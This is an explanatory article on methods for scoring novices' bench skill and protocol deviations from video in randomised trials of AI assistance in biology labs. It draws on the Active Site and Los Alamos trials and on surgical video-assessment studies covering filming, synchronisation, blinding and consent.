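# Scoring laboratory skill and protocol deviations from video in trials of AI assistance

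## What a score of bench work measures

An uplift trial compares what people achieve with AI and without it. In a laboratory trial, the organisers recruit people with little or no training in biology, divide them at random into groups, called arms, and give everyone the same practical task. One arm may use AI models as well as the ordinary internet, while the other may use only the internet. Because the arms are assigned at random, a gap between them that is too large for chance to explain is evidence that the AI caused it. An endpoint is an outcome that the organisers measure and compare between arms, such as the share of people who finish the task. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a standard for reporting tests of AI models' chemical and biological abilities, cautions that training in AI tools can itself distort the comparison, and that giving it to both arms avoids much of this distortion.

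The word "uplift" has no settled meaning. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) points out that the word presupposes an improvement, although a trial's treatment effect can be positive, zero or negative. The paper also notes that OpenAI has used "uplift" for gains between versions of a model instead of gains in people.

Much of the interest in hands-on trials comes from biosecurity, the effort to prevent the misuse of biology. By early 2025, AI models were outscoring biologists on written tests. OpenAI's o3 beat 94% of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties, according to an essay from METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models. It remained unclear whether a novice could use such a model to carry out laboratory tasks they otherwise could not. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological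 laboratory* (Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues, 2025) uses "real uplift" to mean that an AI system raises an untrained person's practical skills to competence in a complex technical task. Trials usually assess the participant's finished sample, which passes or fails a test, rather than the participant's skills directly.

Teaching novices to make something dangerous just to test whether they can learn it would be irresponsible, so these trials use harmless stand-in tasks that require similar handling. Romero-Severson and colleagues put safety first among their criteria for choosing a task. It must involve no hazardous material, and no likely mistake may create a hazard, which is a strict condition because novices mix up reagents. The task should also be representative, meaning close to what someone in a realistic scenario would do with equipment they could get. In *Measuring Mid-2025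 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) used unrelated materials for the separate tasks, none of which contained human pathogens.

A harmless stand-in product, however, matters only as evidence of abilities that would carry over to other work. If a score captures those abilities badly, the organisers learn only who succeeded at a toy task. *Principles and Guidelines* treats this as a question of construct validity, which concerns whether a measure captures the ability of interest or a narrow proxy that happens to be easy to score.

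### A row of food-dye dilutions

About the plainest stand-in is coloured water. The first task in Hong and colleagues' trial was a 15-sample dilution series of tartrazine, a yellow food dye, and a shorter row of five tubes is enough to show how scoring works. The participant uses a pipette, a hand-held tool that draws up and releases the volume on its dial through a disposable plastic tip. Volumes are in microlitres (µL), thousandths of a millilitre. Suppose that several experienced technicians have agreed on a reference protocol, that is, a list of steps and tolerances against which raters compare a performance:

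1. Label five empty tubes 1 to 5.
2. Set the pipette to 500 µL.
3. Fit a tip and dispense 500 µL of water into each tube.
4. Fit a fresh tip.
5. Transfer 500 µL of dye from the stock bottle into tube 1.
6. Mix by drawing the liquid up and releasing it five times.
7. Repeat steps 4 to 6 for tubes 2 to 5, each time taking the 500 µL from the tube just mixed.
8. Reset the pipette to 200 µL and load a sample from each tube into its own well of a plastic plate, in order, with a fresh tip for each tube.
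9. Record the volumes, the well that holds each sample, and anything done differently.

The technicians allow a 2% error in any volume, which is 10 µL either way for 500 µL. They require at least five mixing strokes and allow steps 1 and 2 to be done in either order.

Each transfer combines equal volumes, which halves the concentration of the dye. Tube *n* should therefore hold 1/2ⁿ of the stock's concentration, from a half in tube 1 down to 1/32 in tube 5. In the assay, or laboratory test of the product, a plate reader measures how much light each well absorbs, which gives the concentration. To pass, Hong and colleagues' participants had to get every dilution within 5% of a reference value, and the standard deviation of the repeats could be at most 5% of their mean. The five-tube row can be scored on the first requirement alone, so that it passes if all five tubes are within 5% of their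 targets.

### What a pass or a fail leaves open

Making the row takes ten volumes, five of water and five of dye, and a participant can fail with one wrong volume or pass with all ten wrong. Suppose one participant gets nine volumes exactly right but catches an air bubble in the first transfer of dye and delivers 450 µL. Tube 1 then holds 450 parts of stock in 950, or 47.4% instead of 50%, which is 5.3% too weak. The four later transfers are accurate but carry the error forward, so all five tubes are 5.3% too weak and the row fails. A second participant sets the dial to 450 µL in step 2 and never notices. All ten volumes are wrong by the same amount, so the ratio of water to dye is still one to one, all five tubes are exactly on target, and the row passes.

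A failed sample shows little about where the person went wrong. The problem is worse in longer tasks, because most novices stop partway through. In Hong and colleagues' trial, nine of 153 people completed the core sequence of tasks. A score based only on completion gives the other 144 a zero, whether they nearly finished or never began.

An endpoint also doesn't show why a participant went wrong. Suppose a participant adds 50 µL of dye instead of 500 µL. The AI model may have given the wrong figure, or the participant may have misread the dial. The tube would look the same in both cases, but a more accurate model would fix the first error and might do nothing about the second. Both kinds of error occur in practice. As an example of model error, Romero-Severson and colleagues watched a version of ChatGPT tell volunteers in early sessions at Los Alamos to press red buttons on equipment that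 had none. An endpoint can't separate the two kinds because, as METR's essay notes, a trial measures the combined effect of what a model can do and how well people use it. The essay adds that separating them is laborious, since someone has to go through hundreds of pages to notice where the models gave wrong advice.

Luck can also produce a pass when participants are allowed to retry. Hong and colleagues allowed unlimited attempts, and the median number needed to pass the dye task was eight in the internet arm and five in the AI arm. Someone who passes one time in three and never improves has about a 96% chance of passing at least once in eight attempts (1 − (2/3)⁸). A technician who succeeds nine times in ten has a 99% chance in two attempts. These two people look almost alike if the endpoint is whether a person ever passed. Counting attempts separates them, but the count alone can't show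 whether someone was learning or just retrying until an attempt succeeded.

Evaluations can score more than the final sample. Romero-Severson and colleagues recommend dividing the task into segments and recording the number and type of mistakes in each. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review, recommends that future evaluations measure five things separately: finding information, planning the experiment, troubleshooting, physical execution and recovery from failure. Segments help, but each still ends in its own pass or fail. At Los Alamos, two of the seven participants who eventually got through every day's work failed the final test.

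There is still a good case for the assay, because its result does not depend on anyone's opinion. Romero-Severson and colleagues are interested in mistakes, but they also want outcomes that depend as little as possible on an observer's judgement. A measured optical density, for example, is better than a note that the yield was high. An organiser who only wants to know whether AI lets more novices finish needs little besides the assay. A rater who scores the work itself may reward a participant for moving briskly and looking confident, and if AI advice makes people look confident, the score will rise without any gain in ability. *Principles and Guidelines* calls this kind of contamination construct-irrelevant variance. Watching people work is worthwhile when the question is how they succeeded or failed, but the raters then have to be exact about what they are scoring.

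### Outcome, skill, execution error and deviation

An outcome is what the work achieved. For the dye row, it is the five concentrations and the pass or fail that follows from them. An assay can determine the outcome without anyone watching the participant work. A process score rates how the participant did the work, and it can concern skill, execution errors or deviations.

Skill is the ability behind a performance. *Spatial-temporal attention for video-based assessment of intraoperative surgical skill* uses the word to mean technical or psychomotor skill, which is control of the hands and tools, and that narrow sense also suits bench work. Someone who presses and releases a pipette plunger slowly and evenly, and gets the same 500 µL each time, has this skill. Raters can't see skill directly, so they infer it from performances, and a single row of tubes is a small sample of what a person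 can do.

An execution error is an action or omission that makes a step fail or puts its result at risk. The air bubble in the first transfer is one example. The definition includes risk because many errors do no damage, and an assay cannot detect these near misses. *Supporting laparoscopic general surgery training with digital technology* describes an analysis of 175 videos of keyhole rectal operations in which Curtis and colleagues argued that near misses are common and underreported.

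A deviation is any departure from a stated reference, whether or not it does harm. Suppose a participant ignores step 7 and makes each tube directly from the stock bottle, using 125 µL of dye and 875 µL of water for tube 3, for example. The concentrations are right, and the method is arguably better than the reference because a mistake in one tube no longer carries over to the next. It is still a deviation, but counting it as an error would penalize the participant for a sensible choice.

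Errors and deviations overlap without coinciding, as four events from the dye row show.

| Event at the bench | Execution error? | Deviation? | Result of the assay |
|---|---|---|---|
| An air bubble cuts the first transfer of dye to 450 µL | Yes | Yes | All tubes 5.3% too weak: fail |
| The dial stands at 450 µL for water and dye alike | Yes | Yes | All tubes on target: pass |
| The participant makes every tube straight from the stock, with correct volumes | No | Yes | All tubes on target: pass |
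| The participant leaves froth in a well before the reading | Yes | No, the list has no step about froth | A false reading for a correct tube: possible fail |

Clinical researchers use "protocol deviation" differently, to mean a breach of the plan for the whole study. The US Food and Drug Administration's draft guidance *Protocol Deviations for Clinical Investigations of Drugs, Biological Products, and Devices* (2024) adopts an international definition: "any change, divergence, or departure from the study design or procedures" set out in the protocol. Its examples include a missed visit, enrolling someone who does not meet the entry criteria, and staff learning too early which treatment a patient received. Important deviations are those that might significantly affect the reliability of the data or the rights, safety or well-being of participants.

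Uplift trials also have deviations of this kind. A participant in the internet arm who consults a chatbot on a private phone has broken the study's rules, and so has a staff member who coaches someone at the bench. Hong and colleagues use the term in this clinical sense when they list "protocol deviations" alongside withdrawal from the study among the events they planned for in their analysis. A serious deviation from the study protocol can also prevent a deviation at the bench, since the forbidden chatbot may tell its user to change pipette tips. It is clearer to keep "deviation" for bench work and to call the other kind a breach of the study protocol.

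### Why the methods come from surgery

Surgeons had to solve a similar problem earlier, because patient outcomes reveal manual skill very slowly. Harrison, Drake and colleagues (2016) examined British figures in *Individual surgeon mortality rates*. The median surgeon in their data had done 55 bowel cancer resections in three years, and 3% of patients nationally died within 90 days. Over 55 operations, a surgeon whose true death rate was three times as high would expect about five deaths, compared with fewer than two for a typical colleague. With so few deaths, chance variation would hide most of these differences, and only about one in five surgeons with the tripled rate would stand out statistically. For thyroid operations, where deaths are far rarer, a whole career would probably be too short to detect even a fivefold rate. Outcomes also depend heavily on the patient and the type of operation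 (*Computer Assisted Objective Assessment of Micro-Neurosurgical Skills From Intraoperative Videos*). Surgical researchers therefore turned to watching the work, often on video. Grüter, Van Lieshout and colleagues (2023), in *Video-based tools for surgical quality assessment of technical skills in laparoscopic procedures*, found 41 scoring tools for keyhole surgery alone. Twelve studies had compared scores with patient outcomes, and in eleven of them better scores went with better outcomes.

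That is encouraging for anyone who wants to score pipetting, but the evidence is about surgeons, and eight of the twelve studies concern weight-loss operations. Keyhole surgery is also easier to film because the surgeon already needs a camera to see the work, whereas the organisers of a laboratory trial have to decide where to put one.

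## What hands-on AI trials have recorded so far

Two trials with detailed published methods have had novices do hands-on laboratory work with and without AI. The non-profit Active Site ran the larger one in Cambridge, Massachusetts, in the summer of 2025, and Hong and colleagues reported it in February 2026. The smaller one is the pilot at Los Alamos National Laboratory. Neither team describes filming participants to score them, so the evidence about the novices' work comes from other kinds of records.

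### The records of the Active Site trial

The 153 participants could attend 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks, and they attended an average of 37. Their five tasks were the dye dilutions, cell culture, molecular cloning, virus production and RNA quantification. Hong and colleagues set a goal for each task but supplied no protocol. Participants had to work out a method, choose materials from an inventory that also listed irrelevant ones, and figure out how the equipment worked.

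The team hid from the assessors which arm each sample came from. Each participant labelled samples with a secret code, such as WZQZ, and used a separate pseudonym, such as Wise Wolf, for everything else in the laboratory. Two coordinators collected the samples and had no part in designing the study, assessing the samples or analysing the data. The assessors received samples from both arms in mixed batches, so the time of arrival could not reveal the arm either. Film would be harder to blind than tubes, which don't show who filled them, because the two arms worked in separate spaces and only one had chatbots on its screens.

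Most of the other records came from computers. The REDCap research database held attendance, survey answers and task results, and participants kept their lab notebooks on Google Drive. Monitoring software logged which applications and windows they used and for how long, and the team also had their searches and chats. From these logs, Hong and colleagues calculated that participants in the AI arm sent an average of 23 prompts a day and that 40% of these participants never uploaded an image. Every day, participants filled in the NASA-TLX, a short questionnaire about how demanding and frustrating a task feels, for each task they reported working on, and the two arms gave similar answers.

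The paper's section on data collection lists no video of the bench, and no other record of what participants' hands were doing during the roughly 22,600 hours they spent in the laboratory, at 37 sessions each. Some images in the chat logs may show tubes or instruments, but participants chose what to send, and the internet arm had no chatbot. Trained safety officers watched throughout, according to Active Site's summary of the trial, but neither the summary nor the paper reports a score or a count of errors from them.

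The team had to rely on self-reports for some questions, including whether participants in the internet arm had used chatbots, which were blocked on the study's devices and network. Of the 69 who answered the survey at the end, four said they had used one at least once. Excluding those four changed none of the conclusions, but a survey can't show whether any of the other 65 had forgotten or preferred not to say.

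### Few finishers and 22 steps

The primary endpoint was success in all three core tasks: cell culture, molecular cloning and virus production. Four of the 77 people in the AI arm succeeded (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 in the internet arm (6.6%). Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 40% with AI and 19% without. Because so few people succeeded, the 95% confidence interval for the ratio of the two rates is wide (0.24 to 2.62), so AI could have cut a novice's chances to about a quarter or more than doubled them. The trial is more informative about the absolute gain, because the interval for the difference extends only to about 7 percentage points in AI's favour.

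The AI arm did better on four of the five individual tasks, though none of the differences was statistically significant among all 153 participants. The largest difference was in cell culture, where 69% succeeded with AI and 55% without. The AI arm also finished that task about six days sooner on average. Hong and colleagues treat this figure with caution because participants worked on several tasks in parallel, so elapsed days only roughly indicate working speed.

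The team divided the four tasks after the dye dilutions into 22 steps and looked at how far each participant got. The AI arm led on 21 of the steps. (Active Site's summary gives 16 of 17, which fits a count of the three core tasks alone.) The exception was the end of molecular cloning. There, 22 people in the AI arm and 18 in the internet arm got as far as one acceptable product, but 12 in the AI arm finished, compared with 14 in the internet arm. In a statistical model of the furthest step reached, the probability that AI helped people get further was between 81% and 96%, depending on the task.

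Leading on 21 of 22 steps is weaker evidence than it would be if the steps were independent. People can reach the fourth step of a task only by passing the first three, so an early lead tends to persist. Suppose 80 of 100 people in one arm start a task and 64 of 100 in the other, and half of those remaining drop out at every later step in both arms. The counts are then 80 against 64, 40 against 32, 20 against 16, 10 against 8, and 5 against 4. The first arm leads on all five steps only because more of its people started the task.

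The choice of steps also affects the comparison. Hong and colleagues registered one milestone for each task before the trial, and ten people in each arm reached the milestone for virus production. The later step analysis used a lower cut-off at that stage, and the AI arm was ahead on it.

The steps also rest on different kinds of evidence, as a sorting of the paper's list of definitions makes clear.

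| What counts as reaching the step | Number of steps |
|---|---|
| The participant reports having started the task | 4 |
| The participant requests materials, correct or not | 3 |
| The participant requests the correct materials | 3 |
| The participant makes an attempt or submits something, whatever its quality | 3 |
| A sample or a set of measurements meets a stated standard | 9 |

The first step of each of the four tasks is a "self-reported task start", so 4 of the 22 steps depend on the participant's own report. Participants knew which arm they were in, and the arms may have understood the phrase differently. An hour spent planning with a chatbot may feel more like starting the task than an hour spent watching videos. This does limited harm, because a self-reported start affects the model's result only for participants who got no further. Without those four steps, the AI arm still leads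 on 17 of the remaining 18. But six more steps record only a request for materials, so a participant could reach 10 of the 22 steps without doing any lab work.

### What the notebooks added

The materials people requested turned out to be a poor guide to what they used. In *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, a study for the biosecurity organisation SecureBio and the research institute RAND, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) re-examined the trial's chat transcripts and notebooks, looking closely at the choice of materials for molecular cloning. By the original coding, 60 people in the AI arm requested materials and 56 of them requested the correct ones. Only 12 of those 56 completed the task, so the other 44 appeared to have chosen well and then failed at the lab work.

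Many of the 56, however, had requested several items, only some of them correct. According to the notebooks, which recorded what each person used in their last attempt, 27 of the 60 had used a wrong combination, and four others had the right materials but the wrong method. That left 29 people whose plan could have worked. Of these, 12 succeeded at the bench, a rate of 41%, compared with 21% when the 12 are counted out of 56.

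The 12 finished products were the same, but the novices' bench skill now looked twice as good and the AI's advice much worse. Rodriguez and colleagues conclude that wrong advice may explain part of the trial's low uplift. They treat 41% as an upper estimate, since the people with an unworkable plan might have failed at the bench anyway. Seventeen people had a workable plan and still failed, and their notebooks show why only if they noticed the mistake and wrote it down.

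### The Los Alamos pilot

Romero-Severson and colleagues divided ten laboratory employees, none of whom had done bench work in biology, into two groups of five. One group had ChatGPT o1 and the internet, and the other had only the internet. The task took three days, and each day was graded pass or fail. Anyone who failed could try once more, and the laboratory then tested the finished samples for the protein they should contain.

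| Passes | Internet only | ChatGPT and internet |
|---|---|---|
| First attempt, day 1 | 4 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
| First attempt, day 2 | 1 of 4 | 3 of 5 |
| First attempt, day 3 | 1 of 1 | 3 of 3 |
| Second attempt, day 1 | 2 of 2 | 2 of 2 |
| Second attempt, day 2 | 2 of 4 | 1 of 2 |
| Second attempt, day 3 | 2 of 2 | 1 of 1 |
| Finished within two attempts | 3 of 5 | 4 of 5 |
| Finished samples that passed the final test | 2 of 3 | 3 of 4 |

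These counts come from the paper's table of individual results. The paper's text mentions only one internet participant who succeeded at the second attempt, but the table lists two, which fits the paper's total of three finishers. Two other people in the internet group have no day 1 result for the second attempt. One had already finished, and the other seems to have gone straight to day 2, as did one of the two who succeeded at the second attempt.

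at the second attempt: one had already finished, and the other seems to have gone straight to day 2, as one of the two late finishers also did.

With ten people, the comparison between groups provides very little evidence about whether ChatGPT helped. If ChatGPT made no difference and seven of the ten were going to finish anyway, random assignment alone would put at least four of those seven in the ChatGPT group half the time. Romero-Severson and colleagues accept this, and argue that small trials should aim to describe what happened in rich detail instead of testing for significance.

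Across both groups and both attempts, participants passed day 1 in 13 of 14 tries, day 2 in 7 of 15 and day 3 in 7 of 7, so eight of the nine failures came on day 2. That day involved several operations, and the pass/fail results don't identify which one went wrong. Observers were in the room, but the published results include no count of mistakes or of the help participants received. An expert stepped in when someone got stuck, for example by helping to write another prompt, so a participant who passed may have worked alone or with help.

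### Counting mistakes without relying on opinion

Romero-Severson and colleagues advise counting mistakes segment by segment in the next trial and, ideally, letting people attempt a segment even after failing the one before. The pilot's three-day sequence did not allow such attempts. In the dye task, organisers could allow them by giving every participant a correctly made row of tubes before step 8. Someone who had spoiled the dilutions could then still show whether they could load a plate.

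They also want several observers to take notes independently, because one person will miss things and may see what they expect to see. The observers need clear rules about when to step in, and they should record what participants do with the AI without guessing what they think or feel.

The team prefers outcomes that don't depend on an observer's judgement and warns against those that do. Mistake counts seem to fall into the second group, because a rater has to decide whether a mistake happened and what type it was, whereas a plate reader can measure a concentration.

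A second observer can check a rater's work more easily if the organisers ask for counts ("drew up and released the liquid three times instead of five") instead of opinions ("mixed carelessly"). Many of the mistakes in the dye row can be recorded as counts if the organisers write the definitions before the trial starts. A rating of how smoothly someone handles a pipette can't be fully reduced to counts, so it needs better evidence that independent raters agree. Having several observers also helps, because with only one, readers can't tell how much the notes depend on who took them.

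Measures that need no observer also have weaknesses. Romero-Severson and colleagues list the time to complete a task among the objective measures, but a participant who skips the mixing in step 6 will finish the dye row sooner. Assays also depend on human decisions. Hong and colleagues added an easier standard for moving on from the dye task on the second day of their trial because few people were passing. After the trial, they lowered the pass mark for virus production to match what their own staff could achieve with the materials supplied. They made this second change before they knew which participants were in which arm, so it could not favour either arm. Organisers can guard against bias in video scoring in a similar way, by fixing the rules in advance and, as far as the film allows, hiding each participant's arm from the raters.

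### Later trials

No uplift trial published by early December 2026 appears to have used a validated video score, meaning one that researchers have checked against other evidence of skill. Bench trials of any kind remain scarce. The Active Site trial cost $1.9 million and took four people more than a year, according to METR's essay, which recommends a new round of trials about every six months. Active Site has said it intends to repeat its study, but no repeat seems to have been published. Rodriguez and colleagues used the 2025 data in their analysis, although they found that models from 2026 no longer make several of the mistakes that misled the participants.

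Other organisations have done smaller or less fully described work. Hong and colleagues cite bench studies by Anthropic and by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, and describe them, like the Los Alamos pilot, as small or short. Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK’s AISI finds*, a news story about UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, mentions internal studies in which novices with a language model succeeded at hard laboratory tasks, but it gives no measure of how they worked. OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science*, a benchmark from November 2026, tests whether AI agents can interpret raw experimental data in 100 routine tasks and does not score people doing laboratory work.

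Of the two detailed trials, the one at Los Alamos came closest to filming. In its early sessions, volunteers set up a camera to show their work to a version of ChatGPT that accepts video. Romero-Severson and colleagues describe no scoring of the images, but they report that some volunteers had trouble getting a good view of their workspace.

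## Filming the bench so that it can be scored

The Los Alamos volunteers' trouble in getting a good view is common when filming handwork, because the worker's hands and head get in the way. Huang, Shao and colleagues (2024), in *Comparative analysis of GoPro and digital cameras*, measured how many minutes of six reconstructive operations were lost to a blocked view, poor focus or overexposure. A camera on the surgeon's head lost about 2% of the operation. A camera on a tripod lost 38% on average, and 11% once the team had moved it to point more directly down. In one operation an assistant wore the head camera instead and it lost 28%, so the advantage seems to come from filming along the worker's own line of sight.

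A head camera gives the best view for scoring, but it also reveals the participant's trial arm most clearly, because it films whatever the participant reads, including a chatbot's answers. This makes it an awkward choice for an uplift trial. A camera fixed above the bench and pointing straight down is safer as the main view. A second camera at the side can show how deep the pipette tip goes and how the thumb moves the plunger, and a third can stay pointed at the plate reader's display.

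Fixed cameras still miss fine work. In *Exploring the Feasibility of an Examiner-Worn Neck-Mounted Camera*, Sekine, Nishizaki and colleagues (2026) filmed a medical student placing electrodes on a patient's chest and asked eight raters which of 26 checklist items they could judge. Raters could not judge the item in 21 of 206 responses with fixed cameras, 19 of them about electrode placement, compared with 2 of 208 with a camera around the examiner's neck. But a neck camera requires an examiner at the bench, whom the participant will notice.

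Some recording problems are easy to prevent. Huang and colleagues found that autofocus jumped to the surgeon's hands and that bright lamps washed out the picture, so they locked the focus and exposure before starting. Recording should also begin with the preparations, as *A novel simulator-based checklist for evaluating residents' competence in cerebral angiography* recommends. In the dye task, these include labeling the tubes and setting the dial before any liquid is moved.

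Storage is harder to reduce. The head camera in Huang and colleagues' study produced about 25 gigabytes an hour. At that rate, filming all roughly 22,600 hours of the Active Site trial would have taken about 565 terabytes per camera. This is a reason to lower the resolution or film only some sessions.

### Putting the records on one clock

Film is most useful alongside the chat log and the instrument files, but their clocks may not match. Suppose a participant asks a chatbot how often to mix, then mixes a minute later. If the chat log's clock is two minutes fast, the question appears to come after the mixing, and a rater would conclude that the answer did not influence it.

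For *EgoExOR* (2025), a dataset of operating-room recordings, researchers began each take with a clapper visible to every camera and audible to every headset, then lined up the recordings by hand. *FineBio* (2024), a dataset of mock biology experiments, synchronised its six cameras to within 30 milliseconds by filming a timecode on a monitor. Scoring a dye row needs less precision, since an error of a second rarely changes which event came first. Organisers can show every camera the same running clock, and film the clocks of the laptop and plate reader beside it. Repeating this at the end of the session reveals any drift.

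### What film shows at each step

| Step of the dye task | What film can show | What film cannot show | Record that fills the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Label the tubes | The participant writes on each tube | Small or hidden writing | Photograph of the finished tubes |
| 2. Set the pipette | A hand turns the dial; a close-up may show the number | Whether the pipette delivers that volume | Calibration check of the pipette |
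| 3. Add water | The number and order of additions | The true volume | Balance under the tube rack |
| 4. Fit a fresh tip | The old tip comes off and a new one goes on | Contamination too slight to see | Assay, if the contamination is large enough |
| 5. Transfer dye | The bottle and the tube; perhaps a large air bubble | The true volume | Balance |
| 6. Mix | The number of strokes | Whether the dye is evenly spread | Assay of repeat samples from one tube |
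| 7. Repeat down the row | Which tube the liquid comes from | A transfer behind the participant's hand | Second camera; assay |
| 8. Load the plate | The order of loading, in a close overhead view | The volume in each well | Plate reader file, in part |
| 9. Record the work | When the participant writes or types | What the entry says, unless a camera can read it | Lab notebook |

Volume is the biggest gap in what the film shows. A rater could hardly see the permitted error of 10 µL in a pipette tip. But 500 µL of water weighs about half a gram, and 10 µL weighs about 10 milligrams, which many laboratory balances can detect. A balance that logs the weight of the whole rack records each addition of water as a jump. The log would reveal the error of the participant whose pipette was set to 450 µL throughout, which the plate reader doesn't detect. Raters would need the film as well as the log,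 because a hand resting on the rack also changes the weight.

Organisers could instead ask participants to hold the dial up to the camera, but this would prompt them to check it and so remove some of the mistakes the trial is meant to count. Photographing the tubes afterwards avoids this problem. In *Using video-based examiner score comparison and adjustment (VESCA)*, a study of clinical exams, researchers filmed with two wall cameras and collected the students' labelled specimen tubes between performances to photograph or scan them.

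The exam researchers then kept the first four films of each station that had a clear picture and adequate sound. This is reasonable for comparing examiners, but in a trial it could bias the result, because a participant who works untidily or leans over the tubes may block the camera more often. Organisers should keep every film and give raters a separate code for "cannot see", so that a tip change hidden behind someone's hand is not scored as an omission.

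### Live rating against filmed rating

Ideally, the same people would rate the same performance live and on film. Sekine and colleagues came close to this, with eight raters who scored the electrode task in person and again about a month later from the neck camera's film. The average Cohen's kappa between each rater's live and film scores was 0.67, and individual raters ranged from 0.26 to 0.91. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means the agreement expected by chance. Some of the disagreement may be unrelated to film, because people also change their minds. The calculation leaves out items that raters could not judge, and only one student performed the task.

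In *Development and validation of an objective assessment scale for chest tube insertion* (Ober, Haubruck and colleagues, 2018), 59 medical students each inserted a chest tube into half a pig's thorax. One surgeon scored them in person, and two others scored films that showed only the students' hands and the model. All three scored the same ten steps, each worth one to five points. Ober and colleagues measured agreement with the intraclass correlation coefficient (ICC), which is close to 1 when raters give each performance nearly the same score and close to 0 when differences in scores mostly reflect the rater or chance. The ICC was 0.74 and 0.72 between the live rater and each of the two video raters, and 0.84 between the video raters.

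The confidence intervals for 0.84 and about 0.73 overlap, so the gap between them may not be an effect of filming. There was only one live rater, and the gap could reflect that surgeon's habits. The same surgeon had also taught the students the procedure beforehand. One video rater was stricter than the other, with a median score of 39 against 42, although both watched the same films.

For a trial, it matters more whether a difference between the arms can still be detected on video. Haubruck, Nickel and colleagues (2018), in *Evaluation of App-Based Serious Gaming as a Training Method*, used the same scale in a randomised trial of a training app with 95 students. Neither the live rater nor the two video raters knew who had trained with the app. The app group's median score was 7.5 points higher in the live rating, and 8.0 and 6.5 points higher in the two video ratings. Haubruck and colleagues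 describe the differences on film as smaller overall, but the medians give little support for this. They also report that the app group handled scissors and clamps significantly better in the live rating but not on film. However, the groups' medians for that item differed by one point for all three raters, so the film may have made the difference noisier without hiding it.

A single overhead camera can work for a small open operation, according to Al-Hubaishi, Hillier and colleagues (2023), in *Video-based assessment (VBA) of an open, simulated orthopedic surgical procedure*. Five surgeons rated films of four trainees repairing forearm fractures on cadavers. Their ICC was 0.83, but with so few trainees the 95% confidence interval runs from 0.25 to 0.99. The ICC also seems to describe the average of all five surgeons' ratings, and a single surgeon's score would be less reliable. The study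 did not compare these ratings with live ones, so it can't show what the camera missed. In interviews, the surgeons complained most about the sound, which made it hard to tell how much prompting a trainee had received. Trainees also moved out of the frame, and the raters couldn't see how they worked with their assistants. However, raters could rewind when their attention had lapsed.

Scores from film can be systematically lower than live scores. In *Assessing the Assessment in Emergency Care Training*, Dankbaar, Stegers-Jager and colleagues (2014) had eight raters score films of 22 doctors whom others had assessed live. The average checklist score was 82% on film and 93% live. Dankbaar and colleagues suggest that video raters may miss subtle checks or may judge more objectively from a distance, but their data can't distinguish between these explanations. If raters score everyone in a trial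 from film, uniform strictness does little harm. Scoring one arm live and the other from film would create a spurious difference between them.

### Hiding the arm from the raters

Raters who know which arm a participant is in may see what they expect to see. *The impact of blinding on trial results*, a meta-analysis of clinical trials, concludes that unblinded assessors probably exaggerate a treatment's benefits. The strongest evidence comes from studies that compared blinded and unblinded assessors within the same trial. *Blinded Outcome Assessment Was Infrequently Used and Poorly Reported in Open Trials* reports that earlier reviews estimated the exaggeration at between 27% and 68%, depending on the outcome. In an uplift trial, the bias could go either way, because some raters will expect AI to help and others will doubt it.

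If the arms work in separate rooms, as in the Active Site trial, the background alone reveals which arm a participant is in. The easiest remedy is to give both rooms the same benches, mats, lighting, gloves and cameras before filming. Organisers can then crop the picture to the hands and the work, as Ober and colleagues did by framing the shot. Muting the film removes talk about the chatbot, but also remarks that explain what someone is doing. An editor can add subtitles for speech that doesn't reveal the arm. Blinded raters scored subtitled films in *Validity, reliability and support for implementation of independence-scaled procedural assessment*, a study of keyhole surgery.

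Screens are harder to deal with, because cutting only the moments when participants consult a chatbot would reveal which participants are in the AI arm. The editor therefore has to cut every moment when a participant in either arm consults a screen, and fill each gap with a blank card of the same length. Even then, the number of cards may differ between arms. A participant holding a phone over a tube is another strong clue, since people photograph their work to show it to a chatbot. No editing can hide a method that chatbots recommend more often than websites do, such as making every tube straight from the stock.

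Organisers can test the blinding by asking raters to guess the arm and allowing them to answer "don't know". Most randomised trials never measure how well their blinding worked, according to *A simple blinding index for randomized controlled trials*. A common measure, the Bang index, is the number of correct guesses in one arm minus the number of wrong ones, divided by the total number of answers. If raters watch 40 films from the AI arm and guess right 20 times, guess wrong 12 times and answer "don't know" 8 times, the index is (20 − 12)/40 = 0.20. An index of 1 means every answer was correct, random guessing would give 0, and researchers generally accept values up to 0.30, according to *Between-group differences in resting-state functional connectivity within the brain’s extended triple-network*, a chiropractic trial.

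The index has to be calculated separately for each arm, because a rater who always answers "AI" scores 1 in the AI arm and −1 in the other without knowing which participants had AI. *Is blinding in studies of manual soft tissue mobilisation of the back*, a Swiss trial of a hands-on back treatment, shows a milder version of this pattern. One assessor scored 0.27 for treated participants and −0.23 for controls, which suggests a tendency to guess "treated". Another answered "I do not know" throughout.

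If AI helps, a rater may guess "AI" whenever the work is good, so accurate guesses do not prove that the editing failed. In *Blinding of outcome assessors and its association with outcome*, van der Ende, Roozenbeek and colleagues (2022) examined how assessors' guesses related to patients' outcomes in a stroke trial. Video raters should record their guess after the score, so that it can't influence the score, and give a reason for the guess. A reason such as "I saw a phone" points to a fault in the editing, while "the pipetting was good" may not.

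This editing loses useful information when the consultation itself matters. The edited film may show a participant mixing three times instead of five, but not whether the chatbot recommended three. The edit also removes the pause before the mixing, which might have suggested uncertainty. One solution is to score the film twice. Blinded raters score the edited version first, and the organisers lock those scores before other staff watch the full recording beside the chat log to look for the source of each error. The organisers can then use the blinded scores to compare the arms and the second pass to help explain the results.

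### Consent and access to the footage

Many people who are willing to join a study don't want to be filmed. Of the 144 doctors in Dankbaar and colleagues' study, 86 agreed to filming. In *Measuring the Effect of Examiner Variability*, a study of a clinical exam, only eight of 113 students volunteered. The six whom the researchers filmed were broadly typical in ability, but a trial can't assume that its volunteers will be, especially if people in one arm refuse more often. Organisers can avoid this problem by making filming a condition of entry and obtaining consent before they assign participants to arms, although people who dislike cameras will then stay out of the trial.

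Film can identify people even when it shows only their hands, through a voice, a ring or a tattoo. Sekine and colleagues kept their recordings on a secure server that only the research team could access, and masked faces and name badges in published material where appropriate. Keeping identifying details out of the recording from the start is better still, as in *Cecal retroflexion is infrequently performed in routine practice*, a study of colonoscopies.

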